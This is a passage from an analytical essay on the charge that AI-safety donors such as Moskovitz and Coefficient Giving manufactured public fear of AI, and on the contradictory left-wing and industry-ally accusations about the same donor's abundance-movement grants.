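Sacks is right that the field didn't grow by accident. Coefficient Giving says part of its job is to create missing organizations, and it recently launched Project Tailwind to find and fund people who want to start AI safety groups. But it is open about this, and a funder that starts a research institute hasn't necessarily manufactured public fear.

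Sacks's claim implies that many Americans who distrust AI would trust it if these donors had never given money. That seems unlikely, because people also hear about AI from their jobs, their children's schools and the heads of AI companies. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave loud public warnings in September 2026. She also reports that hostility to AI seems to have grown since Trump officials began attacking effective altruists. She cites a poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, though the poll doesn't show where they got the idea.

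More such charges appeared that autumn. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, focused on Anthropic's allies. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, alleged a planned effort to win public support for a government-ordered slowdown. Coordination is a stronger charge than funding, because groups that share a donor and an opinion may say the same thing without a plan. Proving it would require evidence that people agreed in advance on what to say.

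Ngo had warned in 2024 that something like this would happen. He argued that the AI safety community tends to accumulate money and influence, even when its motives are good, and that outsiders react to this because they can't check its motives. He gave criticism of billionaire funding as an example and advised his colleagues to care more about legitimacy. A later commenter thought he had overestimated how much this could help, because American politics would polarize around AI safety anyway once enough voters cared about it.

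### The same donor in opposite accusations

Left-wing critics see the donors behind abundance as evidence that it serves the AI industry. The New Republic made that argument, citing Moskovitz as part of its evidence. Allies of the AI industry, however, see Moskovitz as bankrolling a campaign to restrict the industry.

Part of the left's case against the abundance movement doesn't depend on donors. A joint report by the Open Markets Institute and the Revolving Door Project argues that the movement's attacks on environmental laws suit the fossil fuel and AI industries, and that Trump's energy appointees have already used the movement's language to justify fossil fuel projects. These industries could benefit from the movement's arguments even if they hadn't funded them.

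To add donors to that case, a critic has to show that the money made abundance groups friendlier to AI companies than their dislike of permits would have anyway. A critic could compare them with unfunded groups that also want faster permits for housing and power lines. If the unfunded groups opposed data centers and the funded ones didn't, the donors would be a good explanation. But groups with and without Coefficient Giving money have backed special compute zones, so the evidence so far leans against that explanation.

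The critic also has to explain why Moskovitz funds groups that want rules much of the industry has fought. One answer is that rich people give to protect their wealth, as *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) argues of large American donors in general. Raji's answer is that strict rules protect the biggest companies. But if funding deregulation and funding regulation both count as proof that a donor is serving the industry, no grant could count against the theory.

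The industry's allies have an easier case on the AI grants, since Coefficient Giving says it wants safeguards, but including the abundance money makes their case much harder. They would need to show that housing or innovation grantees began advocating AI restrictions, and none of those in the earlier comparison supported SB 53. They would also need to explain why donors campaigning against AI would help pay for conferences where speakers discussed how to build more of it.

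Both sides could be right about different money. The AI program pays people who want rules for AI companies, while Chamber of Progress and Nvidia had their own reasons for attending an abundance conference. But the two sides contradict each other when one says Moskovitz's housing grants are for the industry and the other says they are against it.

The Institute for Progress is the easiest example for either side to use. A left-wing critic could cite its support for faster data center permits, and an industry ally could cite its support for limits on chip sales to China.
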